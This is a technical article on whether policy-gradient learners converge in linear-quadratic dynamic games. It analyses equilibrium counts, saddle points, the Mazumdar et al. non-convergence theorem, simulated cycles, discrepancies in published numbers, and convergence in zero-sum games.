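The players' starting gains determine which equilibrium they approach. If we subtract player 2's update from player 1's, most of the terms combine, and with a common step size η we get

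k_1(n+1) − k_2(n+1) = [1 + 2η(ac − 1)/(1 − c²)²] (k_1(n) − k_2(n)).

The difference between the gains grows when c is above 1/a and shrinks when c is below it. Near the symmetric equilibrium, c is about 0.578, which is above 1/2, so any difference grows there and players whose gains differ can't settle at that point. If the steps are small enough to keep the bracket positive, the difference never changes sign, so the player who starts with the higher gain always has the higher gain. If learning settles, that player ends up with a gain of 5/4 and a cost five times the other's, however small its initial lead was.

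The players reach the symmetric equilibrium only if they start with exactly equal gains, because a nonzero difference between the gains does not go to zero. The line k_1 = k_2 is an example of the measure-zero sets that Mazumdar and colleagues describe.

Randomly chosen starting gains miss this line, but an engineer can put two players on it by giving both the same program and the same starting gain. The players stay on the line only while their gradients contain no independent errors.

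As in the earlier saddle game, the players can seem to converge before they separate. With η = 0.01, a small difference between their gains near the symmetric equilibrium doubles roughly every 98 rounds, so gains that start one millionth apart take about 1,600 rounds to differ by 0.1.

The exceptional line is the diagonal only because both players learn equally fast. Suppose player 2 takes steps ten times as large and both start with the same gain, slightly below 0.711. Both need to raise their gains, but player 2 does so faster, which reduces player 1's incentive to raise its own, and player 2 ends up with the larger gain. If they start slightly above 0.711, player 2 cuts its gain faster and player 1 ends up with the larger one. Some starting points still lead to the symmetric equilibrium, but they lie on a different curve.

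*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent in Scalar Two-Agent Infinite-Horizon LQ Games* (Salizzoni and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies gradient learning in this class of games. Cavalagli and colleagues cite it for the finding that the players converge to one of the two outer equilibria rather than to the saddle. Cavalagli and colleagues themselves conclude that repeated best replies are structurally biased against the socially better equilibrium. By the calculation above, gradient play has the same bias when the players' costs are identical.

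Leaving the equilibrium here lowers one player's cost from 1.23 to 0.5 but raises the other's to 2.5, so the total rises by 22 per cent. In the previous section's saddle game, both players gained by leaving the equilibrium.

### How many equilibria can there be?

Salizzoni and colleagues prove that a game with one state variable and two players always has between one and three equilibria, even if the players' costs differ. Their proof assumes, without loss of generality, that a is positive and that both players affect the state equally.

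The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a chain of best replies. Player 2 replies to player 1's gain, and player 1 then replies to player 2's. If player 1 starts with a gain of 0, it ends with a gain above 0. If it starts with a gain of a, it ends with one below a. Since the best replies vary continuously, some starting gain between 0 and a must lead back to itself, and that gain belongs to an equilibrium.

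The game has at most three equilibria. Eliminating one player's gain from the two equilibrium conditions gives a fifth-degree polynomial in the other player's gain. Equilibrium gains lie strictly between 0 and a, but one root is always below 0 and another is always above a, so two of the five roots are always ruled out. In the worked example, the five roots are −0.18, 1/4, 0.711, 5/4 and 2.47.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024), in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games*, show that N players have 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria when |a| is large enough. For a given c, each player's condition is again a quadratic with a larger and a smaller root, so there are 2ᴺ ways to assign the roots to players. Every assignment gives an equilibrium except the one where all players take the smaller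 root, because those gains together are too small to stabilize a very unstable system. Their three-player example has seven equilibria at a = −5 and only one at a = 0.3. They also prove that the equilibrium is unique whenever |a| is below 1, so that the system would settle down without control, and no player has a negative weight on the state.

For players with identical costs, Cavalagli and colleagues, in their paper on games with any number of players, give an explicit condition that is sufficient for the full count. Without discounting, it is

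|a| ≥ (N − 1)√q + √(q + 1).

With q = 5/16 and seven players, this means |a| is about 4.5 or more. Their derivation assumes that certain equations have exactly two usable roots, which they observed numerically but couldn't prove. In their experiments with seven players, the number of equilibria ranged from 1 to 127 (2⁷ − 1) and was largest when the players had similar costs.

Few of these equilibria can attract gradient play. With N players, identical costs, equal step sizes and a positive a, any equilibrium where two or more players use the larger root k is a saddle. Raising one of two such gains slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves c unchanged, so no other player's gradient changes. The gap between the two gains then grows if 2ck is greater than 1 − c², which is always true here because the larger root exceeds the average of the two roots, (1 − c²)/(2c). If a game with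 seven such players has all 127 equilibria, at most seven of them can attract gradient play, and in each of those only one player uses the larger root.

### Why this game cannot cycle

So far we know only what happens near each equilibrium, so learners that leave the symmetric equilibrium could still, in principle, cycle forever without reaching either of the other two. A short calculation rules this out for two players with one state variable and small steps.

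When the steps are very small, the gains follow a smooth path whose velocity has the components −∂J_1/∂k_1 and −∂J_2/∂k_2. Multiply both components by (1 − c²)². This factor is positive throughout the strip |c| < 1, so it changes how fast the players move along their path but not the path itself. The velocity of player i's gain is now

−2 [k_i(1 − c²) − c(q + k_i²)].

The divergence of a velocity field measures whether nearby points spread out or crowd together. To find it here, differentiate each component with respect to that player's own gain and add the results. The terms in ck_i cancel, which leaves

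−2 [2(1 − c²) + 2q + k_1² + k_2²].

Everything inside the bracket is positive, so the divergence is negative at every point of the strip.

By the Bendixson–Dulac test, no learning path can be a closed loop. If one were, the strip would contain the whole region inside the loop, because the strip has no holes. The velocity on the loop points along the loop, so the net flow out of the region would be zero. But that flow equals the integral of the divergence over the region, and this integral is negative.

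By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, if there are finitely many equilibria in the plane, a path that stays bounded and away from the edges of the strip approaches an equilibrium, a closed loop, or a ring of equilibria joined by other paths. The flow argument that rules out the loop also rules out the ring, so every such path approaches an equilibrium.

Each player's contribution to the divergence is still negative when the players have different cost weights on the state and on effort, affect the state with different strengths, or learn at different speeds.

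Convergence depends on small steps. In the worked example, the best reply to 5/4 is 1/4, and the best reply to 1/4 is 5/4. If both players start at 5/4 and switch fully to their best reply in every round, they will alternate between 1/4 and 5/4 forever. In every second round, the state grows by half at each step and their costs are infinite. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies a different learning algorithm, which may converge to one of several locally stable equilibria or oscillate.

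The argument also works only in a plane, which here means with two learned parameters. With three or more, a closed loop no longer separates an inside from an outside, so a negative divergence doesn't rule it out. Cycling under small gradient steps therefore requires more than two learned parameters. Two players who control two state variables learn at least four, and in some of those games gradient play does cycle.

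## What does the non-convergence theorem prove?

With more than one state variable, the algebra soon becomes too hard to do by hand. The general result comes from Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, whose final version appeared in 2020. Their theorem covers LQ games with any number of players and state variables, under four conditions:

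- Each player's weights Q_i and R_i are positive definite.
- At least one player could stabilise the system alone.
- The starting state varies in every direction, so the matrix Σ_0 = E[x(0)x(0)ᵀ] has full rank.
- The game has a Nash equilibrium that is a strict saddle, and no eigenvalue of the game Jacobian there has a real part of zero.

The equilibrium then has a neighbourhood in which gradient play with small enough steps converges to it only from a set of starting points of measure zero. Players who start at random in this neighbourhood therefore converge to the equilibrium with probability zero, even with exact gradients.

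The second condition only ensures that an equilibrium exists. The non-convergence result depends mainly on the fourth condition, and the theorem does not identify which games satisfy it.

### LQ games are not convex games

In a convex game, each player's cost is a convex function of that player's own choice when the other players' choices are fixed. LQ games can fail this condition even though their dynamics are linear and their costs are quadratic. In the earlier single-agent system with A = 0, two gains have finite cost but their average has infinite cost. Adding a second player whose gain is zero leaves player 1's costs unchanged, so the resulting game isn't convex.

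Non-convexity means that theorems about convex games can't settle the question, but it doesn't explain why players miss an equilibrium. In the two-player game with one state variable, player i's cost is (q + k_i²)/(1 − c²), and differentiating twice shows that this is convex in k_i wherever it is finite. The symmetric equilibrium at a = 2 is still a saddle because of the interaction between the players, which doesn't show up when we look at each player's cost only as a function of that player's own variable.

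### Learning can stop only at a Nash equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that in LQ games, all the players' gradients are zero at a stabilising set of gains if and only if those gains are a Nash equilibrium. Gradient play that misses the equilibria therefore fails to converge, whereas in other continuous games it can still settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point of the policy-gradient dynamics. At an equilibrium, each player's gain minimizes that player's cost with the other players' gains fixed, so the gradient of the cost with respect to that gain is zero.

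For the other direction, hold everyone's gain constant except player i's. Player i then faces a single-agent regulator problem, and its current gain already stabilises the system, so the problem has a solution. The gradient domination inequality of Fazel and colleagues applies to it:

J_i(K_i) − min J_i ≤ λ_i ‖∇_i J_i‖², with λ_i = ‖Σ_*‖ / (σ_min(Σ_0)² σ_min(R_i)).

Here Σ_* is the matrix Σ_K when player i uses its best reply, and σ_min is a matrix's smallest singular value. The left side is how much player i could lower its cost by switching to its best reply. If the gradient is zero, the right side is zero, so player i cannot lower its cost by switching. When this holds for every player, the gains are a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is global because the comparison covers every alternative gain, including distant ones.

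Zhang and colleagues had already proved a similar result for zero-sum LQ games, but they needed extra conditions on the matrix P. The maximising player in a zero-sum game benefits from large deviations of the state, which amounts to a negative weight on them. The general-sum result assumes positive weights, so neither result is a special case of the other.

The full-rank condition enters through σ_min(Σ_0), which is in the denominator of λ_i. If the state has two variables, two possible starting states that point in different directions are enough to satisfy it. Without the condition, the second state variable could start at zero and stay there under the players' current gains. The gains on this variable would then only multiply zero, so their gradients would be zero whatever their values. Learning would never correct these gains, even if a slight disturbance would make the variable grow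 without bound. The players could then stop at gains that don't solve the coupled Riccati equations. The game Jacobian would also have zero as an eigenvalue, which the theorem's fourth condition excludes. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) impose the same condition on LQ games in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* and say it ensures sufficient exploration.

### The gradient is smooth wherever the system is stable

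In 2018, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry proved a general theorem on saddles that requires a single bound L on the game Jacobian. LQ games have no such bound, but a bound near the equilibrium is enough for a local result, and one exists if the joint gradient field ω varies smoothly there.

The gradient formula contains the gains themselves, the closed-loop matrix Ā, and the matrices P_i and Σ_K. Only P_i and Σ_K could cause trouble, because they come from infinite sums. Σ_K satisfies the equation

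Σ_K = Σ_0 + Ā Σ_K Āᵀ.

If we stack the entries of Σ_K into one long vector, this becomes an ordinary system of linear equations,

(I − Ā⊗Ā) vec(Σ_K) = vec(Σ_0),

where Ā⊗Ā, the Kronecker product, is the matrix that does to the stacked vector what multiplying by Ā and Āᵀ does to Σ_K. Its eigenvalues are the products of pairs of eigenvalues of Ā. Under stabilising gains these products all have absolute value below 1, so I − Ā⊗Ā is invertible. The implicit function theorem then implies that Σ_K changes smoothly with the gains, and the same argument works for each P_i. Zhang and colleagues had used this method for two players in zero-sum games, and Mazumdar and colleagues extended it to N players.

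The paper states that ω is twice continuously differentiable, but ω in fact has derivatives of every order on the stabilising policies. This is because solving the linear equations gives Σ_K and P_i as ratios of polynomials in the gains. With one state variable and x(0) = 1, for example, Σ_K is 1/(1 − c²). The derivatives grow without limit near the edge of the stabilising set.

### Almost every start near a saddle misses it

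Choose a ball U around the equilibrium that is small enough for the game Jacobian to stretch no vector by a factor of L or more anywhere in U, and let every step size γ_i be below 1/L. Write one round of learning as

g(K) = K − Γω(K),

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of step sizes. If two joint policies K and K′ in U led to the same place, then K − K′ would equal Γ(ω(K) − ω(K′)). But the length of the right side is less than that of K − K′ unless the two policies are identical. So g never merges two policies in U. Its derivative I − ΓDω is also invertible, so g has a smooth inverse.

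The rest of the argument follows the general proof. By the stable manifold theorem, the starting points from which a path stays close to the equilibrium lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues of I − ΓDω with absolute value at most 1. At a saddle, at least one eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, so the surface has no volume. For example, two players with one action each and two state variables learn four numbers. If two of the four eigenvalues exceed 1 in absolute value, the surface is two-dimensional in a four-dimensional space.

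The proof counts only paths that stay inside the neighbourhood U, so it doesn't exclude players who leave U and later return to the equilibrium. This gap looks easy to close. Each entry of g is a ratio of polynomials and the stabilising policies form a connected set, so g can fail to have a local inverse only on a set of measure zero. Running rounds backwards from a set of measure zero therefore gives another set of measure zero, even far from the equilibrium.

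The proof's other weak point is its treatment of step sizes, which may differ between players. It infers that I − ΓDω has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1 because Dω has an eigenvalue with negative real part. This inference is correct when all players use the same step size. With unequal steps, the eigenvalues of ΓDω matter instead. Chasnov and colleagues noted, for players who choose vectors, that relative speeds can change whether an equilibrium attracts. If Dω has an odd number of negative real eigenvalues, its determinant is negative. Positive step sizes can't change that sign, so the equilibrium still repels in some direction. Otherwise, the eigenvalues of ΓDω have to be checked directly. Mazumdar and colleagues plot learning paths for two two-player games. In both, two eigenvalues have negative real parts, but the players use equal steps, so the proof's inference holds.

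The theorem also needs a stronger assumption about the random start than the one Mazumdar and colleagues state. They require only that the distribution of starting gains has U as its support. Such a distribution could still place positive probability exactly on the equilibrium, and players who started there would stay. The result holds if the distribution has a density, as a uniform or normal distribution does.

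### When the equilibrium is the only one

With constant step sizes, gradient play can converge to a stabilising set of gains only if ω is zero there, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium. If the game's only Nash equilibrium is a saddle, gradient play fails to converge to it from almost every nearby starting point. From those starting points, the players' gains therefore can't converge to any stabilising policy.

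In *Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games Has No Convergence Guarantees*, a workshop version of the paper, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues point out that the joint gradient is zero at only one point when the equilibrium is unique and Σ_0 has full rank. A later paper, *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, cites the result for the claim that gradient learners may fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one. It also reports persistent oscillation in its own, different algorithm when the only equilibrium is locally unstable.

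With two players and one state variable, a unique equilibrium can't be a saddle. The proof that an equilibrium exists used a chain of best replies that maps a gain of 0 to a higher gain and a gain of a to a lower one. If only one gain maps to itself, the graph of the chain crosses the diagonal once, from above to below, so its slope there is at most 1. That slope equals the product of the two players' interactions divided by the product of their own curvatures, and a saddle requires it to be greater than 1.

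In larger games, the evidence that the equilibrium is unique is less firm than the theorem. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the equilibria in some of their sampled games as the only stationary points, but they found them with an iterative method that returns one equilibrium per game. They mention algebraic methods that compute every equilibrium, but chose the simpler procedure. The theorem doesn't depend on uniqueness because it holds for each saddle separately, but the conclusion that the players converge nowhere does depend on it.

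### Saddles, guarantees and cycles

The theorem would apply to no LQ games if none had a saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues couldn't find a manageable formula for the game Jacobian, since each P_i depends on every player's gains, so they sampled games at random and computed the eigenvalues numerically. We can show that saddles exist without a computer, because the symmetric equilibrium of the one-variable game with a = 2 is a saddle. That game also meets the other three conditions. The evidence that a game's unique equilibrium can be a saddle is numerical. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter where the eigenvalues' negative real parts are well away from zero, because small errors don't change their sign.

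In the one-variable game, players who miss the symmetric equilibrium can still settle at one of the unequal ones. So when a game has several equilibria, proving that players miss one of them may not show that they fail to converge.

The phrase "no guarantees of convergence" in the paper's title applies to LQ games as a class. A guarantee would have to hold in every game that meets the stated assumptions, so one counterexample refutes it. Gradient play still converges in many games, such as the one-variable game when a is below 1.70.

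As in the earlier saddle game, changing a shared step size doesn't help the players converge. The proof assumes small steps only so that each round of learning is reversible. Small steps don't cause the players to move away from the equilibrium.

The theorem contains no estimate of how long the players take to leave the equilibrium or how far they go. Near the equilibrium, a displacement in a repelling direction doubles about every 0.7/(η|α|) rounds, where α is the real part of the eigenvalue. In one of the simulated games, α is −0.01 and η is 0.05, so the displacement takes roughly 1,400 rounds to double. The players might also end up circling so close to the equilibrium that the difference in cost hardly matters.

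The theorem doesn't prove that cycles exist. In their earlier paper on continuous games, Mazumdar and colleagues state that their result on saddles doesn't address convergence to other kinds of limiting behaviour. The players' policies might approach a cycle, change chaotically or move towards the boundary of the set of stabilising policies. Li and colleagues cite the LQ paper for the possibility that policy gradient converges to limit cycles, but the support for this comes from the paper's simulations.

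### Estimated gradients and actor-critic methods

The theorem assumes exact gradients, which real agents rarely have. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to agents who estimate their gradients without bias and reduce their step sizes over time. As the steps shrink, the random errors average out and the gains follow the continuous-time equation

dK/ds = −ω(K),

where s is a continuous version of learning time. A saddle is unstable under this equation.

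Mazumdar and colleagues support this in the LQ paper only by citing classical results. Their own theorem on noisy learning doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that a single bound on how fast the gradients change holds everywhere. A 1990 theorem by Robin Pemantle, which they reproduce in the general paper, fits better because its conditions concern only a neighbourhood of the unstable point. It requires ω to be twice continuously differentiable, which they proved for LQ games. Its conditions on the errors and step sizes resemble those of their own theorem, except that the errors themselves must be bounded, not only their variance. In an LQ game a noisy step can also destabilise the system, after which the gradient no longer exists, but in that case the learners don't reach the equilibrium either.

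In practice the errors don't quite average to zero. Fazel and colleagues call their simulation-based estimates biased, because each run stops after finitely many steps and the perturbations of the gain have finite size. As in other smooth games, a slight bias would move the saddle only a little, so the players would avoid a point close to the true equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues extend the claim to actor-critic methods, in which a critic learns to predict future costs and an actor uses the predictions to adjust the policy. They argue that these methods must have the same problem because they approximate the same continuous-time equation. This is convincing if the critic learns fast enough to stay accurate while the policies change. In an LQ game, the critic can at least represent the correct prediction, because each player's future cost is the quadratic function xᵀP_i x. If the critic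 lags behind, its errors affect the policy updates, so one would have to examine the stability of the actors and critics together. The argument also doesn't cover methods that rescale the gradient or add a penalty to it, because those follow a different equation.

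## How common is the failure, and what do the learners do instead?

The theorem doesn't establish how many games have a saddle, or where the players go after they leave one. Mazumdar and colleagues investigated both questions by simulation. They searched at random for games whose equilibrium repels gradient play, then ran the learning process in some of them.

### The random search

With one state variable, two players who take small steps can't cycle, so the search used the next case up: two players, two state variables and one action each. Each player's gain is then a pair of numbers, and the players learn four numbers in total. The search used

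B_1 = (1, 1), B_2 = (b, 1), R_1 = 0.01, R_2 = r,

Q_1 = diag(0.01, 1), Q_2 = diag(1, q),

where B_1 and B_2 are columns and diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. For each choice of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A with all four entries uniform between 0 and 1.

They found an equilibrium of each game by Lyapunov iterations. With all the gains fixed, the equation for each P_i is linear and easy to solve. The solutions give new gains, and the procedure repeats until the gains stop changing. They then computed the game Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every step of a computer program, and checked the signs of its eigenvalues.

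| Varied | Held fixed | Share of games with a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| r, from 0 to 1 | b = 0, q = 0.01 | at least 5%, and about 25% near r = 0.35 |
| q, from 0 to 1 | b = 0, r = 0.1 | at least 5% |
| b, from −0.5 to 0.5 | q = 0.01, r = 0.1 | none found |

Between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had a saddle, depending on the setting. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that such games are "quite common" and that policy gradient could miss an equilibrium in up to one in four problems of this kind. The 25 per cent figure is based on 1,000 games, so its margin of error is only about three percentage points.

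The rows of the table conflict, however. All three include or come very close to the setting b = 0, q = 0.01, r = 0.1. According to the first two rows, at least 50 of the 1,000 games there should have a saddle, but the third row lists none. If the true share were 5 per cent, the chance of finding no saddle in 1,000 games would be less than one in 10²².

Even if the search skipped that exact setting in one of the rows, saddles should still turn up at nearby values of b, because a saddle whose eigenvalues are clearly away from zero persists under a small change in b. Most likely, the paper misstates one of the fixed parameters. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest, from the third row, that some system structures may allow stronger convergence guarantees. That may be true, but the row is weak evidence for it.

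### What the percentages measure

The search covered a family of games in which the players' interests conflict strongly. Player 1 cares almost entirely about the second state variable, and when q is small, player 2 cares almost entirely about the first. But when b = 0, player 2's action directly moves only the second variable, so player 2 can influence the first only by disturbing the one player 1 wants to keep at zero. The share of saddles need not be the same in games where the players' interests are closer, or where each player directly controls what it cares about.

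In the one-variable game, how often we find a saddle depends heavily on the family of games we sample. With q = 5/16, the symmetric equilibrium is a saddle when a is above about 1.70. If we drew a uniformly between 0 and 1, none of the games would have a saddle. About 15 per cent would if we drew it uniformly between 0 and 2, and about 83 per cent would if we drew it uniformly between 0 and 10.

The players can still settle elsewhere in all of those games, so the share of games with a saddle is not the share in which learning never settles. The random search didn't check whether each equilibrium was unique, and Hambly and colleagues note that uniqueness is unclear in this setting. The search could also have missed saddles in games where the iterations returned an attracting equilibrium.

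### Two games and their cycles

Mazumdar and colleagues published two of the games in full. Both have b = 0, q = 0.147 and r = 0.01, so

B_1 = (1, 1), B_2 = (0, 1), Q_1 = diag(0.01, 1), Q_2 = diag(1, 0.147), R_1 = R_2 = 0.01.

This combination doesn't appear in any row of the table above. The two games differ only in A.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.588, 0.028) and (0.570, 0.056) | (0.511, 0.064) and (0.533, 0.993) |
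| Largest eigenvalue of A | about 0.62 | about 1.06 |
| Reported eigenvalues of the game Jacobian | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i |

The first system is stable without control, because the largest eigenvalue of its A is below 1, but the second is not. Learning can therefore fail whether or not the system is stable without control. In the one-variable game, by contrast, the equilibrium is unique and attracting whenever the system is stable without control. Each system in the random search had exactly an even chance of being unstable, because its A was a 2 × 2 matrix with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

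In the learning runs, the players started within a distance of 0.25 of their equilibrium gains and used a step size of 0.05. In both games they moved away from the equilibrium and ended up on what looks like a closed loop around it. Runs from different starting points reached the same loop.

The reported eigenvalues suggest that the players leave the two equilibria in different ways. In the first game, both negative eigenvalues are real, so the players at first move away without rotating. A displacement doubles in about 66 rounds in one direction and 230 in another. The players later go round a loop, which can't be predicted from these eigenvalues because they describe only motion near the equilibrium. In the second game, the players spiral outwards. Each lap takes about 1,600 rounds and slightly more than doubles their distance from the equilibrium.

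The step size doesn't explain the departure. In the spiralling game, finite steps cause less than 2 per cent of the growth, and the rest would occur with continuous learning. Mazumdar and colleagues say that the cycles can also occur with arbitrarily small steps. This is plausible, but all their reported runs use a step size of 0.05.

They also added a third player to the second game, with B_3 = (0, 1), R_3 = 0.01 and state weights half as large as player 2's. The three players, who learn six numbers in total, again appeared to converge to a cycle.

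Nobody has proved that these loops are limit cycles. A path that drifts very slowly, or nearly repeats itself for a long time before changing course, can look the same in a simulation. Salizzoni and colleagues give this warning about apparent cycles in their Riccati recursion, and it applies equally to learning paths. A limit cycle is still the most natural interpretation, because the results from different starting points agree.

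### Why averaging doesn't recover the equilibrium

In some classical games, cycling does little harm if the goal is only to compute an equilibrium. For example, players can learn rock-paper-scissors with multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards moves that have done well. Their choices keep changing, but their average over time matches the equilibrium, so an engineer could record that average and use it as the policy.

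Mazumdar and colleagues averaged each player's gains in their two LQ games, but the averages didn't approach the equilibrium in either one. They suggest this may be because the equilibrium is a saddle, whereas the equilibria in the classical examples neither attract nor repel, but they leave the question open.

Averaging the policies over a cycle should not be expected to give the equilibrium in an LQ game. After a full lap of a cycle the gains are back where they started, so the steps add up to zero. With a constant step size, the average of the joint gradient field ω around the loop is therefore zero. If ω is linear, as in the circling game, this average equals the value of ω at the average policy, so the average policy has zero gradients and is the equilibrium. In an LQ game ω is a ratio of polynomials, so its average over the loop need not equal its value at the average policy.

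If ω were linear, players who left a repelling equilibrium would keep moving away forever. Only a nonlinear ω can keep them on a limit cycle, and that nonlinearity also makes the averaging argument fail.

Using the average gains doesn't guarantee that either player does well against the other. The average might not even stabilise the system, because the set of stabilising policies isn't convex. If the agents learn while they operate, averaging afterwards also doesn't change the costs they have already incurred.

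### A mismatch in the published numbers

The parameters that Mazumdar and colleagues give for their two games don't seem to produce the eigenvalues they report. We can check this through the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the game Jacobian. At an equilibrium of a two-player game with one action each, this is

2 tr(Σ_K) [R_1 + B_1ᵀP_1B_1 + R_2 + B_2ᵀP_2B_2],

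where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The first game, as printed, has an equilibrium at about K_1 = (0.513, 0.044) and K_2 = (0.052, 0.011). At that equilibrium, tr(Σ_K) is about 2.11 and the bracket is about 1.18, so the eigenvalues should add up to roughly 5.0, but the reported ones add up to 12.6. For the second game, the same calculation gives a sum below 6, while the reported sum is 10.3.

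The difference also affects the signs of the eigenvalues. At this equilibrium of the first game, all four are positive, at about 4.9, 0.05, 0.006 and 0.0001. The equilibrium therefore attracts the players, but so slowly in one direction that a displacement takes more than 100,000 rounds to halve with a step size of 0.05. An attracting equilibrium also fits the result of Hambly and colleagues, whose players converged in the printed game with natural policy gradient over a ten-step horizon, even without noise.

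Either the paper misprints a parameter, or the Lyapunov iterations converged to a different equilibrium of the same game. Neither would affect the theorem, but the printed parameters of the first game are not reliable for reproducing the cycles.

The slow direction comes from the choice of starting states. In both games the system starts at (1, 1) or (1, 1.1) with equal probability. These two states point in almost the same direction, so Σ_0 has full rank, as the theorem requires, but is nearly singular, with eigenvalues of about 2.1 and 0.001. The players therefore get very little information about how their policies perform in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue.

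The starting states don't affect where the equilibria are, but they can affect whether an equilibrium attracts the players. At an equilibrium, the game Jacobian is the product of a matrix that doesn't depend on the starting states and a matrix built from copies of Σ_K. Since Σ_K is positive definite, changing the starting states can't change the sign of the Jacobian's determinant, just as unequal step sizes can't. A negative determinant would therefore guarantee that a saddle stays a saddle, but the eigenvalues reported for both published games give a positive determinant. With more varied starting states, the same equilibria might attract the players. The percentages from the random search could also depend on the starting states, and the paper doesn't specify which ones the search used.

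### Later evidence

Li and colleagues reproduced the cycling in 2025 with ordinary policy gradient. They used the A matrix and starting states of the first game, but changed B_1 to (1, 0.1) and q to 0.0147, a tenth of the published value. This is good evidence that the cycling occurs, since a separate group observed it in a game with the same stable A matrix. But a single game can't show how often learning fails, and this result doesn't confirm the published example as printed.

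The 2025 study by Salizzoni and colleagues comes closest to a larger survey. They generated random games with different numbers of players and state variables, 10,000 for each combination according to the text and 100,000 according to a caption. Their Riccati recursion always converged with one state variable, but converged less often as the number of state variables grew. When it cycled, short cycles were more common than long ones, and cycle length hardly depended on the number of players or state variables.

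The recursion and gradient learning don't necessarily fail in the same games. In one of the random games, with three players and two state variables, the recursion kept oscillating even though gradient descent had found an equilibrium. It would still be worth testing whether gradient learning also fails more often as the number of state variables grows.

The 2020 search appears to be the only published count of how often policy gradient itself fails. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (September 2026) still cites that paper for the failure of local convergence. A new count could settle most of the doubts about the old one if researchers computed every equilibrium of each game, varied the starting states, and ran the learners as well as checking eigenvalues.

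## In which linear-quadratic games does policy gradient reach equilibrium?

With two players and one state variable, gradient play can't cycle if the steps are small. For larger games, researchers have proved convergence only by adding assumptions. Hambly and colleagues rely on noise in the system. The results below instead restrict the players' costs, or what each player can see and influence. Some also change how the players learn, so they no longer learn independently.

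### Zero-sum games near the equilibrium

In a zero-sum LQ game, player 1 tries to keep the state small and player 2 tries to make it large. Player 1 pays

J = E[ Σ_t ( xᵀQx + u_1ᵀR_1u_1 − u_2ᵀR_2u_2 ) ],

and player 2 pays −J. Control engineers use these games to design robust controllers. Player 1 is the controller, and player 2 stands for the worst disturbance that the controller might face.

Let H_11 and H_22 contain the second derivatives of J with respect to each player's own gain, and let H_12 contain the mixed ones. Since player 2's cost is −J, the game Jacobian has the rows

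(H_11, H_12) and (−H_12ᵀ, −H_22).

Averaging the Jacobian with its transpose gives its symmetric part S. The off-diagonal blocks cancel, so S is block diagonal with blocks H_11 and −H_22.

If v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the real part of λ is v\*Sv, where v\* is the conjugate transpose of v. At a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, J curves upwards in player 1's gain and downwards in player 2's, so H_11 and −H_22 are both positive definite. Every eigenvalue therefore has a positive real part. The interaction between the players can make them rotate around the equilibrium but can't turn it into a saddle, so the equilibrium attracts independent learners that take small enough steps.

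The argument works for any ratio of step sizes. If the step sizes are γ_1 and γ_2, dividing each player's gains by the square root of its step size turns the off-diagonal blocks into √(γ_1γ_2) H_12 and minus its transpose, which still cancel.

In LQ games, we can write the curvatures explicitly. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) uses the fact that player 1's curvature at an equilibrium depends on R_1 + B_1ᵀPB_1 and player 2's on R_2 − B_2ᵀPB_2, where xᵀPx is player 1's future cost from state x. If both matrices are positive definite and the starting state varies in every direction, the equilibrium is non-degenerate. The condition on player 2 means that the penalty for its extra effort must exceed its gain from the larger state deviation.

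In the game x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), with Q = 2/3, R_1 = 1, R_2 = 4 and x(0) = 1, the equilibrium gains are 2/3 and −1/6. The controller therefore pushes the state towards zero while the disturbance pushes it away, and together they halve the state at every step. The game Jacobian has rows of about (6.22, 3.56) and (−3.56, 7.11), and its eigenvalues are about 6.67 ± 3.53i. Learners that start near the equilibrium spiral into it if their step size is below about 0.23.

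### Zero-sum games from further away

The eigenvalue argument applies only near the equilibrium. Further away, gradient steps in a zero-sum game may leave the set of stabilising policies. In a single-agent regulator, the cost goes to infinity at the edge of this set, which keeps small gradient steps inside. Bu and colleagues point out that the cost in a zero-sum game need not do this, because player 2's effort lowers player 1's cost.

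In the example, suppose player 2 uses a gain of −1. The system is then stable as long as player 1's gain is between 1 and 3. As player 1's gain falls towards 1, its cost falls without limit, because the state decays ever more slowly and player 2 keeps incurring penalties for its control inputs. If player 1 starts at a gain of 2 and follows its gradient, its gain therefore moves towards 1, where the system stops being stable.

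Zhang and colleagues avoid this by restricting player 2's gain, K_2, in their turn-taking algorithms. For a fixed K_2, player 1 faces a regulator problem with Q − K_2ᵀR_2K_2 in place of Q. If this matrix is positive definite, the theorem of Fazel and colleagues applies, and player 1 can find its best reply by policy gradient. The algorithms therefore keep K_2 in a set where the matrix is positive definite by a chosen margin. If a gradient step takes K_2 outside this set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point in the set. In the example, this limits player 2's gain to between about −0.41 and 0.41.

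Taking turns turns the game back into a problem with a single objective. Player 2 climbs the function

g(K_2) = min over K_1 of J(K_1, K_2),

which already includes player 1's reply. Player 2 doesn't need to work out how that reply will change, because at player 1's best reply a small change in K_1 has no first-order effect on J. The gradient of g is therefore player 2's ordinary gradient, evaluated at the best reply.

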